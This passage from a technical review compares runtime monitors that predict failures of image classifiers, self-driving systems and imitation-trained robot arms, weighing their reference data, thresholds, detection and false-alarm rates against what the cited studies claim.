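| Correctly classified images only | 0.77 | 0.68 |

They compared the two versions scenario by scenario with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which accounts for the direction and relative size of each difference. The success-only reference had higher recall (p = 2.6 × 10⁻⁹) and lower precision (p = 1.6 × 10⁻³). The drop in precision was consistent enough to be statistically significant, but too small to show in the rounded averages.

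Recall could not have fallen in any scenario, because removing images from the reference either shrinks a box or leaves it unchanged. The success-only monitor therefore raises every alarm that the other version raises, and possibly more. The experiment shows how much recall rose and how many extra false alarms came with it.

The paper concludes that the monitor detects more errors without discarding additional valid predictions. This slightly overstates the result. Suppose a network makes 1,000 errors. At a precision of 0.68, raising recall from 0.75 to 0.77 catches 20 more errors and adds about nine false alarms. Because precision fell slightly, the number of added false alarms is probably higher, and given the rounding it could be as high as about 25. The extra false alarms may still be worth accepting where a missed error is dangerous.

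The average gain is small partly because the two references are almost identical. The ResNet that the researchers used as an illustration misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images (about 0.25%, or 13 per class). In a two-dimensional projection, many of these images lay far from the compact clusters of correctly classified images and made the boxes much larger. The researchers warn against relying on such projections, so they ran the full experiment.

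The real boxes also have many more than two dimensions. An error that falls outside the larger box on any neuron raises an alarm with either reference, and an error inside the smaller box never raises one. The choice of reference matters only for errors inside the larger box but outside the smaller one.

Leaving out misclassified images will often remove little from the reference if the network is highly accurate. *OpenMix* (2023) notes that such networks may misclassify few or none of their training images, which is a drawback for methods that learn from those errors. Leaving out errors could matter more if the builder used images that the network had not trained on. On CIFAR-100, the network would misclassify about 27% of those.

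### Adding labelled errors

*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) makes a labelled reference by keeping the misclassified images and giving them their own boxes. The monitor accepts a prediction if the new image falls only in a box of correct examples, returns "uncertain" if it falls in both kinds of box, and rejects the prediction otherwise.

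A success-only monitor with the same boxes of correct examples would also reject everything outside them. The labelled errors therefore change the verdict only where their boxes overlap the boxes of correct examples, where the monitor answers "uncertain" instead of accepting. In tests on handwritten digits, the two often did not overlap, or Wu and colleagues could remove the overlap by using smaller boxes. They caution that shrinking the boxes until each holds a single image makes them pointless.

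Labelled errors can also help to set a threshold. Dang and colleagues tested this with the same three image collections and nine kinds of out-of-distribution data. Thresholds worked best when the tuning data included examples of the specific problem the monitor would later face. Adding a mixture of other problems did not help. When the problem wasn't known in advance, tuning on ordinary images alone worked better, though these images were also labelled to show which predictions were wrong.

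### Finding a runway

The two terms have since acquired other meanings. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), Dario, Chenevier and colleagues classify monitors mainly by the signals they use. In their scheme, an out-of-distribution monitor examines the input, and an out-of-model-scope monitor examines the network's activations or outputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) calls an input out-of-model-scope if the network's internal representation lacks the features that the prediction relies on, which can cause an error but is not itself an error.

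Dario and colleagues tested both kinds of monitor on a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their out-of-distribution monitor measured brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are), and flagged images whose values were extreme compared with the training set. Their out-of-model-scope monitor used boxes built only from correct detections, following Guérin and colleagues. The rates below are calculated from the shares of images they report.

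| Test images | Network wrong | Image-property monitor: detection / false alarm rate | Box monitor: detection / false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 20% | 20% / 19% | 20% / 8% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Medium random noise | 60% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 37% |

On the ordinary test set, the image-property monitor was barely better than raising alarms at random. The box monitor caught the same share of errors with less than half the false alarms. In fog and noise, the image-property monitor caught nearly every error because it rejected nearly every image, which Dario and colleagues consider acceptable if such conditions are rare. The box monitor missed most errors in both conditions, and in noise it was more likely to flag a correct detection than a wrong one. Dario and colleagues suggest that noise disturbs the activations the box monitor depends on,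 and they recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images before using it.

These results do not show how much the success-only reference helped, because the two monitors also used different signals. The researchers did not test a version of the box monitor with wrong detections in its reference data.

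## Driving: learning from uneventful driving or from recorded failures

A single steering decision is harder to judge than an image classification, because a car that steers slightly too far left in one frame can correct itself in the next, and nobody knows the ideal steering angle for a new road. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019) therefore defined failure as hitting something or leaving the road. Their monitor, SelfOracle, learns from uneventful driving and is meant to raise an alarm several seconds before either event. Several later studies have used it as a baseline.

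### How SelfOracle works

In the study, a network steers each car by imitating human drivers. It takes images from a front camera and predicts the steering angle a human would choose. SelfOracle receives the same images but no information about steering.

It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. After training on images of ordinary driving, the autoencoder rebuilds similar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the n pixel values of the image x and those of the rebuilt image x′:

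e = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

To set the threshold, the researchers fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the errors on the training images. The designer chooses an acceptable false alarm rate ε and sets the threshold so that a share ε of the fitted curve lies above it. Unlike a conformal threshold, this one is accurate only if the curve fits the errors well. In one example, the curve had a shape parameter of 15 and a rate of 392, which gives an average error of about 0.038 and a threshold of about 0.065 for a 1% false alarm rate. The monitor averages the error over several recent frames before comparing it with the threshold, so a single odd frame is less likely to cause an alarm.

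### Which frames counted as normal

The researchers collected the reference data by driving the car themselves in the Udacity simulator, a program for training and testing driving networks. They drove ten laps on each of three tracks, covering both directions, in the simulator's default sunny weather, and recorded 124,638 images from three cameras. They altered some images, for example by flipping them or changing their brightness, to widen the range of scenes the autoencoder learned to rebuild.

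Driving quality had almost no effect on which frames the researchers chose. They capped the speed at 30 mph to keep the driving smooth and the car in its lane, but the paper does not describe checking individual laps or removing frames of bad driving. A frame counted as normal if a person had driven the car in default conditions. These human demonstrations were probably nearly all successful, but they lacked the outcome check that defines a success-only reference. A careless lap would have affected the monitor only through what the cameras saw, for instance by adding views from the edge of the road to the normal frames.

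In the test, "normal" had a different meaning. The researchers ran three driving networks on each track in eight conditions: the default, a day and night cycle, and rain, snow and fog, each with and without that cycle. They divided the recordings into windows of about three seconds. They labelled a window anomalous if the car crashed or left the road a little over four seconds after it ended, and normal if no such event was near. A stretch of rain that the car drove through safely was therefore normal in the test, although the reference contained nothing like it.

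### False alarms in drivable weather

The table gives results for the version of SelfOracle with the highest detection rate at the 5% setting, which used a variational autoencoder.

| Intended false alarm rate | Failures detected | False alarms in default conditions | False alarms in altered conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% |

False alarms stayed below the intended rate in default conditions, but in altered conditions they were more than twice the intended rate at the 5% setting and five times at the 1% setting. The weather effects rose and fell over a 60-second cycle, so the car spent much of each run in rain or fog that changed the image but left the road drivable. The reconstruction error still rose, because it measures how unfamiliar the image is. The threshold was fitted to sunny driving, so this harmless novelty triggered false alarms.

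At the 5% setting, the monitor raised 405 correct alarms and 1,027 false ones in altered conditions, so 28% of its alarms preceded a failure. The paper's introduction reports the 77% detection rate alongside a 1% false alarm rate in default conditions, but the results give a false alarm rate of 4.6% in those conditions.

How well the threshold fit also mattered. Another version, which predicted each frame from the previous ones, had nearly the same AUROC (0.915 against 0.924), but at the 5% setting it caught only 10% of failures because its threshold was so high that it never raised an alarm in default conditions.

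Stocco, Weiss and colleagues report that SelfOracle gave warnings up to six seconds before a crash, and that its performance hardly declined as they moved the prediction further from the crash. They found this surprising and advise caution. The simulated weather changed gradually, so images looked unusual long before the car was in trouble. A monitor that only detected bad weather would also warn early, so the warning time is weak evidence that SelfOracle can predict crashes.

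### Acting on alarms and retraining after false ones

*DeepGuard* (Hussain, Ali and Hong, 2021) used the same kind of reference data, with 120,624 images of sunny driving on the same three tracks. Its best versions predicted 93% of failures for one driving network, 83% for another and 80% for a third. It also slowed the car, braked hard or switched off autonomous driving, depending on the size of the reconstruction error. These responses prevented 89% of the predicted failures. Grading the response also makes it less disruptive to flag harmless novelty such as light rain, because the car can slow down instead of making an emergency stop.

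Stocco and Tonella tried to reduce the false alarms by retraining the monitor on frames that had caused them. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, describe this work as continual learning. It makes the choice of reference data depend partly on outcomes, because someone has to establish that an alarm was false before adding its frames.

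Retraining can also hide failures. Suppose a car drives safely through 95 of 100 stretches of moderate rain and leaves the road in the other five. If all 100 look alike to the camera, adding the 95 safe stretches to the training data also lowers the reconstruction error for the five dangerous ones, which removes the correct alarms along with the false ones. Retraining therefore works best when the images contain some sign of which stretches are dangerous.

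### When the car fails in sunshine

Unfamiliar weather is only one cause of failure. Hodge and colleagues distinguish between inputs outside the conditions a system was built for, such as a Chinese traffic sign shown to a car designed for Europe, and errors within those conditions. Grewal and colleagues tested monitors on both, using 265 failures from recorded simulator runs. Some runs took place in extreme or milder weather. In others, the weather was sunny but researchers had deliberately introduced defects into the driving network.

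SelfOracle was compared with two alternatives, ThirdEye and a deep ensemble. ThirdEye computes its score from attention maps, which show the parts of an image that most influence the driving network. The deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same design, each trained from a different random starting point. All of them predict a steering angle for the same image, and the score is the variance of their predictions.

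The table shows the average detection rate and precision for warnings one, two and three seconds before a failure.

| Runs | SelfOracle: detection / precision | ThirdEye: detection / precision | Ensemble of 10: detection / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather or light | 95% / 72% | 94% / 19% | 100% / 42% |
| Milder weather | 84% / 44% | 75% / 12% | 92% / 96% |
| Faulty network in sunshine | 57% / 65% | 95% / 43% | 95% / 100% |

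SelfOracle did well in extreme weather but much worse when a faulty network drove in sunshine, where its detection rate was only 41% three seconds before the failure and 82% one second before. SelfOracle uses only camera images, which probably still show an ordinary sunny road at three seconds and look unusual by one second, when the car is very close to the edge.

The ensemble caught most of them with almost the same reference data. Its networks also trained on human driving in sunny conditions, and the researchers set its threshold from sunny runs without failures. But the ensemble learned from steering angles as well as images, so its score rises when the right steering angle is uncertain, even in an otherwise ordinary scene. Changing the signal and score therefore made a large difference, even with nearly the same episodes.

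These figures probably overstate the performance of all three methods somewhat, because Grewal and colleagues report each at the confidence level that worked best on the same runs. Precision is also hard to interpret, because they first say that they counted false alarms in normal simulations, but later say that they measured precision in anomalous conditions. The ensemble consisted of newly trained networks that could complete laps without mishap, and they scored images from runs that other networks had driven. Its score therefore measures how much these networks disagree about what to do next, not the uncertainty of the network that was driving, even when that network was faulty.

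### Learning from simulated collisions

All the monitors described so far learned from uneventful driving. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) compared such a monitor with one that also learned from crashes, using Baidu's complete driving system, Apollo, in the CARLA simulator. In one scenario other vehicles cut in on a highway, and in the other the car crossed an intersection while other vehicles turned across its path.

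Both monitors received the messages that Apollo's parts exchange: detected obstacles, their predicted movements, the planned path and the control commands. The first was an autoencoder in the style of SelfOracle, trained on collision-free frames. The second was a classifier trained on frames labelled as dangerous if a collision followed within three seconds. The highway training set contained 36 collisions in 107 runs, and the intersection set contained 137 in 177.

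The researchers set each threshold to give a false alarm rate of 5% per frame. The numbers of runs with at least one alarm can be calculated from the precision and detection rates they report.

| Scenario and reference data | AUROC for frames | Dangerous frames detected | Collision runs with an alarm | Collision-free runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, collision-free frames | 0.579 | 11% | 24 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
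| Highway, labelled frames | 0.774 | 49% | 25 of 25 | 42 of 50 |
| Intersection, collision-free frames | 0.714 | 23% | 82 of 99 | 32 of 33 |
| Intersection, labelled frames | 0.918 | 65% | 98 of 99 | 26 of 33 |

The labelled monitor was much better at identifying dangerous frames. On the highway, only 5.7% of the autoencoder's frame alarms were correct, barely above the 3.8% of all frames that were dangerous. Reconstruction error was evidently not very different for traffic before a collision than for other traffic.

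But with this threshold neither monitor could reliably distinguish whole runs that ended in a collision from those that did not. A highway run contained about 430 frames on average, so even a low false alarm rate per frame gave most safe runs at least one alarm. Requiring three consecutive frames above the threshold only reduced the number of safe runs in which the labelled monitor raised an alarm from 42 to 39. A stricter threshold, set for 1% of frames, worked better at the intersection, where the labelled monitor raised an alarm in 64 of 99 collision runs and only 4 of 33 safe ones.

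The labelled monitor's median warning came 4.2 seconds before a highway collision, although its training labels marked only the last three seconds as unsafe. At least half of those warnings therefore came on frames labelled safe, and some of them may have been false alarms. At the intersection, the median was 2.8 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for a simple rule based on the time to collision.

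The comparison favours labels in two ways. The test collisions came from the same two scenarios as the training collisions, so the monitor trained on labels never had to detect a new kind of crash. The monitors also differed in design, since the one trained on labels was a classifier built to combine information across Apollo's parts and over several frames. The results show that labelled failures can be very useful for detecting recurring kinds of collision, but not how much of the gain came from the labels.

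Cheng and colleagues also used the monitor's mistakes to decide what data to collect next. For each simulated run, they calculated the average gap between the predicted risk and the true label. They then generated more runs similar to those with large or widely varying gaps, added them to the reference and retrained the monitor. This adds dangerous situations that the monitor missed, which retraining on false alarms alone does not. Each method was given six hours of simulation. On dangerous situations that the monitor had previously missed, this method beat random sampling and a search for collisions by up to 13.2 points on F1, a score that combines precision and detection rate.

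### Learning from disagreement with a human driver

Researchers cannot crash real cars hundreds of times to obtain labels, so Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, compared a network's predictions with a human driver's actions. They trained the network on recordings of human driving in Switzerland to predict the driver's speed and steering angle. They labelled a scene hazardous if either prediction was too far from what the driver did at any point in the next two seconds. The network never controlled the car, so these failures had no consequences.

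The researchers divided about 150,000 recorded sequences into three equal parts. They trained the driving network on the first part and the failure predictor on the second, then tested both on the third. They used separate training data because a network makes unrealistically few mistakes on the data it was trained on, which would leave the predictor with few failures to learn from. Accurate image classifiers cause the same problem.

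In the test, Hecker and colleagues gave the scenes with the highest predicted risk to the human driver. This removed more failures than handing over at regular intervals or when the driving network was most uncertain. With a quarter of the driving time given to the human, the gain over regular handovers was 19% when a deviation of 5 degrees or 2 km/h counted as a failure, but 154% when the limits were 10 degrees and 5 km/h. They suggest that noise in the recorded driving had too much influence on the failure labels under the stricter limits.

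Many of the labelled failures occurred at intersections, partly because the network had no information about the driver's destination. If it predicted going straight and the driver turned left, the scene counted as hazardous even if both choices were safe. The predictor could therefore improve its score by recognising intersections, whether or not the network would have handled them well.

### Learning from takeovers

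Disengagements during test drives are a label closer to real failure. In a disengagement, a human driver takes over from the autonomous system because the car's safety system requires it or the driver decides to step in. *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020) describes a predictor trained on recorded disengagements from BMW test cars. It averaged the failure probabilities from two models, one using camera images and the other using the car's motion. It predicted failures seven seconds ahead with accuracy above 85% and a false alarm rate of 20%.

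Kuhn's *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (2022) uses data from six months of driving around Munich, which yielded 2,549 disengagements. Kuhn labeled the ten seconds before each disengagement a failure and randomly selected an equal number of ten-second sequences from undisturbed driving as successes. The failure label applied to every moment of a failure sequence, including moments when the car was still driving well.

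The best single image model had an AUROC of 0.917. An ensemble trained only on successful driving to predict steering, with disagreement between its networks as the score, reached 0.635. This gap is surprising given how well ensembles did in the simulator study by Grewal and colleagues. One likely reason is that the simulated failures involved unfamiliar weather or cars drifting out of position, while BMW's cars often disengaged in traffic that may have resembled the ensemble's training data. The ensemble was also a stand-in for BMW's driving system, so its uncertainty need not match that system's weaknesses, whereas the disengagement records came from the system itself.

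But the labels also let the motion-based model learn to use speed as a shortcut. The test cars drove more slowly before disengagements than in the randomly selected successes, so the model's typical errors were failures at unusually high speed and successes at unusually low speed. A monitor has the same problem if it learns to detect green towels because most episodes with green towels failed.

The image model may have learned something similar about places. It identified more than 82% of disengagements seven seconds in advance, close to its average over the whole sequence. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers nearly 100 metres in that time, so the specific problem may not yet be visible. Kuhn and colleagues say that the model learns to detect generally challenging situations, such as crowded intersections. A warning about these could help a driver prepare, but most drives through crowded intersections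 involve no takeover. A harder test would compare disengagements with successful drives through the same places at similar speeds.

Because the data contain equal numbers of successes and failures, they also don't show how many false alarms such a predictor would raise on the road. Kuhn's final system, which combined images, motion and planned paths, predicted over 86% of disengagements seven seconds ahead, with a false alarm rate below 15%. If one ten-second stretch in 1,000 ended in a disengagement and the false alarm rate were 15% per stretch, fewer than 1% of the system's alarms would be correct.

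### Whether a takeover is a sound label for failure

Kuhn acknowledges that not every disengagement would have ended in a crash. A cautious driver may take over when the car is about to brake by itself, and once the driver has acted, nobody can observe what the car would have done. Such a takeover is recorded as a failure even though the car would have handled the situation. If half of all takeovers were unnecessary, a monitor that perfectly predicted real failures would appear to miss half of the recorded failures, and a monitor that had learned what makes test drivers nervous would score higher.

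Failures can also be mislabelled as successes. This happens when the car drives dangerously and neither its inattentive driver nor its own safety system intervenes. Kuhn notes that test cars still have accidents with safety drivers on board, so drivers do not catch every failure. The missed failures end up in the reference data as examples of successful driving.

The car's safety system triggers an automatic disengagement when, for example, another vehicle is too close or the system is not confident enough about a detected object. A predictor trained on these disengagements learns partly to anticipate rules that the car already applies. That can give the driver more time, but it does not reveal dangers the rules overlook. Driver-initiated takeovers are more useful for finding those dangers, because the car would have carried on. They also depend more on how cautious the driver is, so it would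 help to report results for the two kinds of disengagement separately.

Whether the label is good enough depends on the alarm's purpose. If the alarm is meant to prepare a driver for a likely takeover, a takeover is almost exactly the right event to predict, even if it later proves unnecessary. Seven seconds may still be too short, since Kuhn cites a simulator study in which drivers who had not been watching the road needed up to 40 seconds to regain full control. If the alarm will make the car brake or stop, the label has to reflect what would have happened without the driver. Engineers could estimate this by replaying recorded takeovers in a simulator with the driver's intervention removed, although the estimate would depend on how realistically the simulator reproduced the car and the surrounding traffic.

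## Robot arms: learning from successful runs alone

A robot arm trained by imitation already has a success-only reference, because the human demonstrations it learned from nearly always show people completing the task. Many policies trained this way are generative. The policy uses the latest camera images and joint readings to sample a short sequence of future actions from a learned distribution, carries out the first few, and then plans again. Two samples for the same scene can differ a lot, because the demonstrations may show people reaching around an obstacle on either side.

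Xu and colleagues designed their monitor, FAIL-Detect, for such policies. They derive its score from the human demonstrations and its threshold from the robot's own successful runs.

### How FAIL-Detect scores an observation

FAIL-Detect combines image features and joint readings into one list of numbers, with 274 entries in a simulated task where the robot fits a nut onto a rod and 4,176 when a real robot folds a towel. Densities are hard to estimate for lists this long, so logpZO, the best of the scores that Xu and colleagues tried, converts observations into random noise and measures the result.

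1. In training, a network f receives mixtures of a demonstration observation O and random noise Z drawn from standard bell curves. Each mixture is O + s(Z − O), with s between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict the direction from observation to noise, Z − O.
2. At runtime, the monitor takes one step in the predicted direction from the new observation, which gives Z′ = O + f(O, 0).
3. The score is the squared length of Z′.

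The researchers reason that the network should turn a familiar observation into ordinary noise and an unfamiliar one into something further from zero. With a single step, however, the best prediction at s = 0 points to the average noise, which is zero, because the training noise is independent of the observation. A perfectly trained network would therefore give every demonstration-like observation a score of zero, and any remaining score is the network's error. In this respect logpZO resembles SelfOracle's reconstruction error. Neither score contains information about whether the task will succeed.

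The score uses only the two most recent observations. Xu and colleagues also found that their learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images.

### A threshold that changes during the task

Like the monitor for the robot that closed a microwave door, FAIL-Detect uses a threshold that varies during the task. The builder splits the robot's successful episodes into two groups and averages the first group's scores at each time step. For each episode in the second group, the builder finds the largest amount by which its score exceeds that average, usually scaled by how much scores vary at that step. The threshold is the average plus a margin wide enough that about 95% of the second group's episodes stay within it throughout.

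This procedure has a conformal guarantee of at most 5% false alarms on successes of the same kind if the margin comes from at least 19 successes. It came from at least 70 for the simulated tasks, but from only 12 to 18 for the real spill-cleaning task, which is too few for the guarantee.

The researchers also tried the varying threshold on STAC, a score by Agia and colleagues that adds up the changes in a robot's plans over a run. In the nut task, successful runs took 151 steps on average, but STAC with its original fixed threshold raised alarms at step 352 on average. With the varying threshold, the average fell to step 119. STAC's total keeps growing during a run, so a run that continues long past the usual finishing time will eventually exceed a fixed threshold. Römer and colleagues likewise concluded that cumulative scores detect failures mainly by their length.

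### FAIL-Detect's results

Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks and two real ones. They compared its scores with STAC and with a novelty score based on an observation's distance from clusters of demonstration features. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raise no alarm. Chance performance is 50%.

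The best score for each task averaged about 76% accuracy in simulation and 74% on real robots. Accuracy would probably be somewhat lower with a single score chosen in advance. logpZO was the most consistent, ranking among the top three in 11 of 16 accuracy comparisons in simulation and 9 of 12 on real robots. The scores quickest to detect failures raised alarms, on average, before a successful run would have finished. logpZO took at most 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC, which was too slow for the real-robot tests.

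A threshold set from ordinary successful runs still worked well when the researchers raised a simulated camera by 10 cm during the run. On real robots, the monitor did much worse when the starting scene changed, at times raising an alarm on almost every successful run.

The green towel was one of these changes. Xu and colleagues describe failure as typical with this towel, but by their own counts one policy succeeded in 52% of 50 runs and another in 76%. The unfamiliar towel was therefore often harmless. They observe that successes in the changed scenes were often slow or jerky, and suggest that these should perhaps count as failures. That may be sensible if jerky movement is dangerous, but otherwise it changes the definition of failure to match what the monitor flags.

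Their other solution is to recalibrate the threshold on successful runs from the new setting. This improved results on the real robots, but someone has to anticipate each change and collect successful runs under it before using the monitor.

### Comparing what happened with what should follow

Some failures are hard to see in any single image. For example, a needle that has slipped to a slightly different angle may look ordinary in every frame. The monitor in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* therefore uses a world model, which learns what the camera is likely to show after a given series of actions.

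The model learns from human demonstrations, 250 for each simulated task and 100 for each real one. It receives four recent frames and the robot's next four commands, and learns the range of images that could follow. The monitor then takes the image that actually followed, runs it backwards through the model to noise, and measures the squared length of the result. This is similar to logpZO, except that the score also depends on the earlier frames and the commands. The threshold comes from the robot's own successful runs, 19 per task.

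The researchers tested the monitor on 320 failed and 80 successful runs across four tasks: picking up a needle, placing a ring over a post, pulling back tissue and inserting a shunt. The robot failed on its own in 90 of the failed runs, and the researchers caused the other 230 failures. These are the results with a camera on the robot's wrist.

| Score | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
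| World model, actual image | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| World model without the robot's commands | 83.4% | 3.8% |
| logpZO | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| World model, prediction error | 19.7% | 7.5% |

Prediction error uses the same model but measures the distance between the actual image and a single predicted one. If tissue can move in several acceptable ways, a successful run may end up far from that prediction, which raises the threshold and causes the monitor to miss failures. Even when the researchers used the test results to set thresholds that allowed 5% false alarms, prediction error caught only 29.1% of failures, compared with 96.9% for the main score, so the choice of threshold does not explain the gap.

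Camera position mattered almost as much. With a fixed camera, the main score raised no false alarms but caught only 46.2% of failures, probably because many happened close to the instrument tip. The monitor did better on failures the researchers caused (98.7%) than on those that arose naturally (87.8%), so the overall rate depends partly on the mix of the two in the test set.

Unexpectedly, the robot's successful runs had slightly lower peak scores than held-out human demonstrations, and the scores varied less. A threshold set from demonstrations would probably have been too high and missed more failures.

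All 80 successful runs took place without deliberate changes, so the study does not test whether the monitor flags harmless novelty. The monitor caught all ten failures in which an extra needle appeared during tissue retraction. But no successful run contained an extra needle, so the results cannot show whether the monitor responded to the failure or to the needle. When simulated blood covered the image, the alarm came 0.07 seconds after the marked start, which suggests that the monitor responded to the blood itself.

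### Requiring both novelty and uncertainty

FIPER, a monitor by Römer and colleagues, raises an alarm only when the observation is novel and the policy's choice of action is also uncertain. Its reference data and thresholds both come from the robot's successful runs in familiar scenes. The tests also included successful runs in altered scenes.

FIPER measures novelty with two networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce the first network's output on observations from successful runs. The novelty score is the difference between their outputs, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar observations.

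To measure uncertainty, FIPER draws between 30 and 256 action sequences for the same scene. It divides space into cells and calculates the share p of planned positions that fall in each cell at each future step. The entropy at that step is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

and the score adds up the entropies over the planned steps. Suppose half the plans pass to the left of an obstacle and half to the right, with each half in one cell. The entropy is 1 bit, however far apart the two routes are. If the plans are spread evenly over eight cells, it is 3 bits. Variance would be a poor substitute, because two clear routes that lie far apart can have a higher variance than real indecision.

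FIPER adds up each score over recent steps, so a brief oddity is less likely to raise an alarm. If the blocks are larger than usual but the robot's plans remain clear, FIPER doesn't raise one. This prevents false alarms over harmless novelty, but it also means FIPER can miss a robot that confidently does the wrong thing in a new scene, or one that hesitates and fails in a familiar scene.

Römer and colleagues measured this trade-off by comparing FIPER with a version that raised an alarm when either score was high. The table gives averages over five tasks.

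| Threshold | Both scores high: detection / false alarm rate | Either score high: detection / false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Set separately for each moment | 91% / 35% | 100% / 95% |
| Varying, calibrated on whole runs | 72% / 16% | 98% / 82% |
| Constant, calibrated on whole runs | 59% / 13% | 93% / 57% |

With the most sensitive threshold, requiring both scores lowered the false alarm rate by 60 percentage points and the detection rate by only nine. With the constant threshold, it lowered the detection rate by 34 points. FIPER's main results come from the most sensitive threshold, which has no conformal guarantee.

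With that threshold, FIPER had a balanced accuracy of 78%, compared with 69% for logpZO and 68% for STAC. Its correct alarms came after 30% of the maximum episode length on average, compared with 35% for logpZO and 42% for STAC. The researchers chose each method's threshold type and number of recent steps using the test results, so all these figures are probably somewhat optimistic. FIPER also raised many false alarms on some tasks, flagging 43% of successful runs when a robot sorted blocks and 56% when it pushed a T-shaped object into place.

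Action uncertainty accounted for most of the monitor's performance, with a balanced accuracy of 74% on its own. Also requiring novelty changed the detection and false alarm rates by no more than three percentage points on the three simulated tasks. Most of the average improvement came from a real robot pushing a chair, where balanced accuracy rose from 80% to 96% on only 20 test runs.

### Uncertainty without a novelty score

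If uncertainty provides most of the signal, a monitor may not need to learn what normal observations look like. STAC, part of a larger monitor called Sentinel, compares a robot's successive plans over the moments that both cover. A robot may go left or right around an obstacle, but it should not keep switching between the two. Agia and colleagues used the robot's own successful runs only to set the threshold, with 50 runs per simulated task and 10 for a real one.

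STAC was tested on two simulated robots closing a box. When the boxes were unfamiliar sizes, the robots succeeded 41% of the time. Three novelty scores based on image features raised an alarm in all of these successes. STAC raised an alarm in 7% of them and caught 99% of the failures.

STAC did much worse in later tests. When Römer and colleagues applied it to block sorting, it caught only 9% of failures and had a balanced accuracy of 48%. They explain that plans can also change abruptly when a robot commits to one of several good options. On the T-shaped object, Agia and colleagues reported a balanced accuracy above 90%, but Römer and colleagues obtained 71% using runs from the same dataset. They had replaced STAC's running total with a sum over recent steps, which probably explains part of the drop, because the greater length of failed runs no longer raised their scores as much.

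Another way to measure uncertainty is to change the policy slightly and see whether its plans change. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) made four copies of a policy and applied small random changes to each copy's weights. Their score is the variance of the actions planned by the original and its copies, all starting from the same random noise. If training has firmly determined what to do in a scene, small changes to the weights should have little effect on the planned actions.

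This score needs no training, and its threshold comes from the robot's own successful runs in familiar conditions. However, Lee and Har chose the size of the weight changes using runs that included failures, ten of them in the real-robot experiment, so the method needs a few failures for tuning.

In tests on 6,000 simulated runs with moved objects, changed surroundings or altered object appearance, the weight-change score had an average AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.736 for a novelty score like the one in FIPER. In one set of tasks with changed surroundings, the robot still succeeded 76% of the time. On those tasks, the AUROC was 0.803 for weight changes but only 0.559 for novelty, which suggests that unfamiliar surroundings were a poor predictor of failure.

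Tests on a real robot gave the opposite result. The robot had learned to put a green cup in a box and was tested with a black one. The novelty score had an AUROC of 0.948, against 0.862 for weight changes. Its balanced accuracy of 91% means that at least 81% of the successful black-cup runs raised no alarm, even though the monitor's reference contained only green cups. Lee and Har suggest that novelty may be more closely related to failure when a robot does a single task in a constrained setting. Unlike the green towel result, this one shows that a new colour does not always cause false alarms, even with a success-only reference.

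### Checking whether the robot is making progress

STAC caught only 44% of failures in tests where most failures were consistent, such as the robot stopping in place or putting an object in the wrong spot. Sentinel therefore adds a vision-language model, which uses video of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit to assess whether the robot is failing. This part of the monitor needs no reference data.

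The two together caught 93% of the failures in these tests, but raised the false alarm rate by seven percentage points. On a real robot pushing a chair, they caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successes. The vision-language model also worked fairly well in new conditions. With the unfamiliar boxes, it flagged 5% of successes and caught 69% of failures. But it was slow. GPT-4o, one of the models used in 2024, took an average of 14 seconds to respond.

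*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) estimates a robot's progress through a task from the activations of its policy, a vision-language-action model that turns images and written instructions into robot movements. The probe is a weighted sum of these activations, trained only on successful human demonstrations. The training label at time t in a demonstration of length T is the fraction of time remaining, 1 − t/T, so nobody has to label progress or failures by hand for training. The researchers hand-labelled failures only to test the monitor.

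If successful demonstrations last T̄ steps on average, the anomaly score is

(estimated fraction remaining) − (1 − t/T̄)

so it rises when the robot falls behind schedule. Held-out demonstrations set the threshold. Suppose the average demonstration lasts 100 steps. At step 60, a robot on schedule should have 40% of the task left. If the probe estimates 70%, the score is 0.3. But a slow run that will succeed after 150 steps also scores 0.3 at step 90, because it has 40% left when the schedule allows only 10%. New conditions that merely slow the robot down can therefore cause false alarms.

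After step 100, the expected fraction remaining becomes negative, so the score keeps rising even if the probe's estimate stays the same. Failed runs that continue to the time limit will score highly for this reason alone. In simulation, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.909 for whole episodes, but the paper does not compare it with a simple step count. At a 5% false alarm rate, the monitor had caught 19% of failures halfway through the episode and 64% by the end.

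The probe stayed accurate on tasks missing from its training data. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained monitors on three tasks and tested them on three others, repeating this for every possible split. The probe's AUROC was almost unchanged at 0.900, while logpZO's fell from 0.904 to 0.634. The robot's policy had already been trained on all of these tasks, so they were new only to the monitors. This makes the experiment a useful test of harmless novelty, but it does not show how the probe would respond to a task that was also new to the policy.

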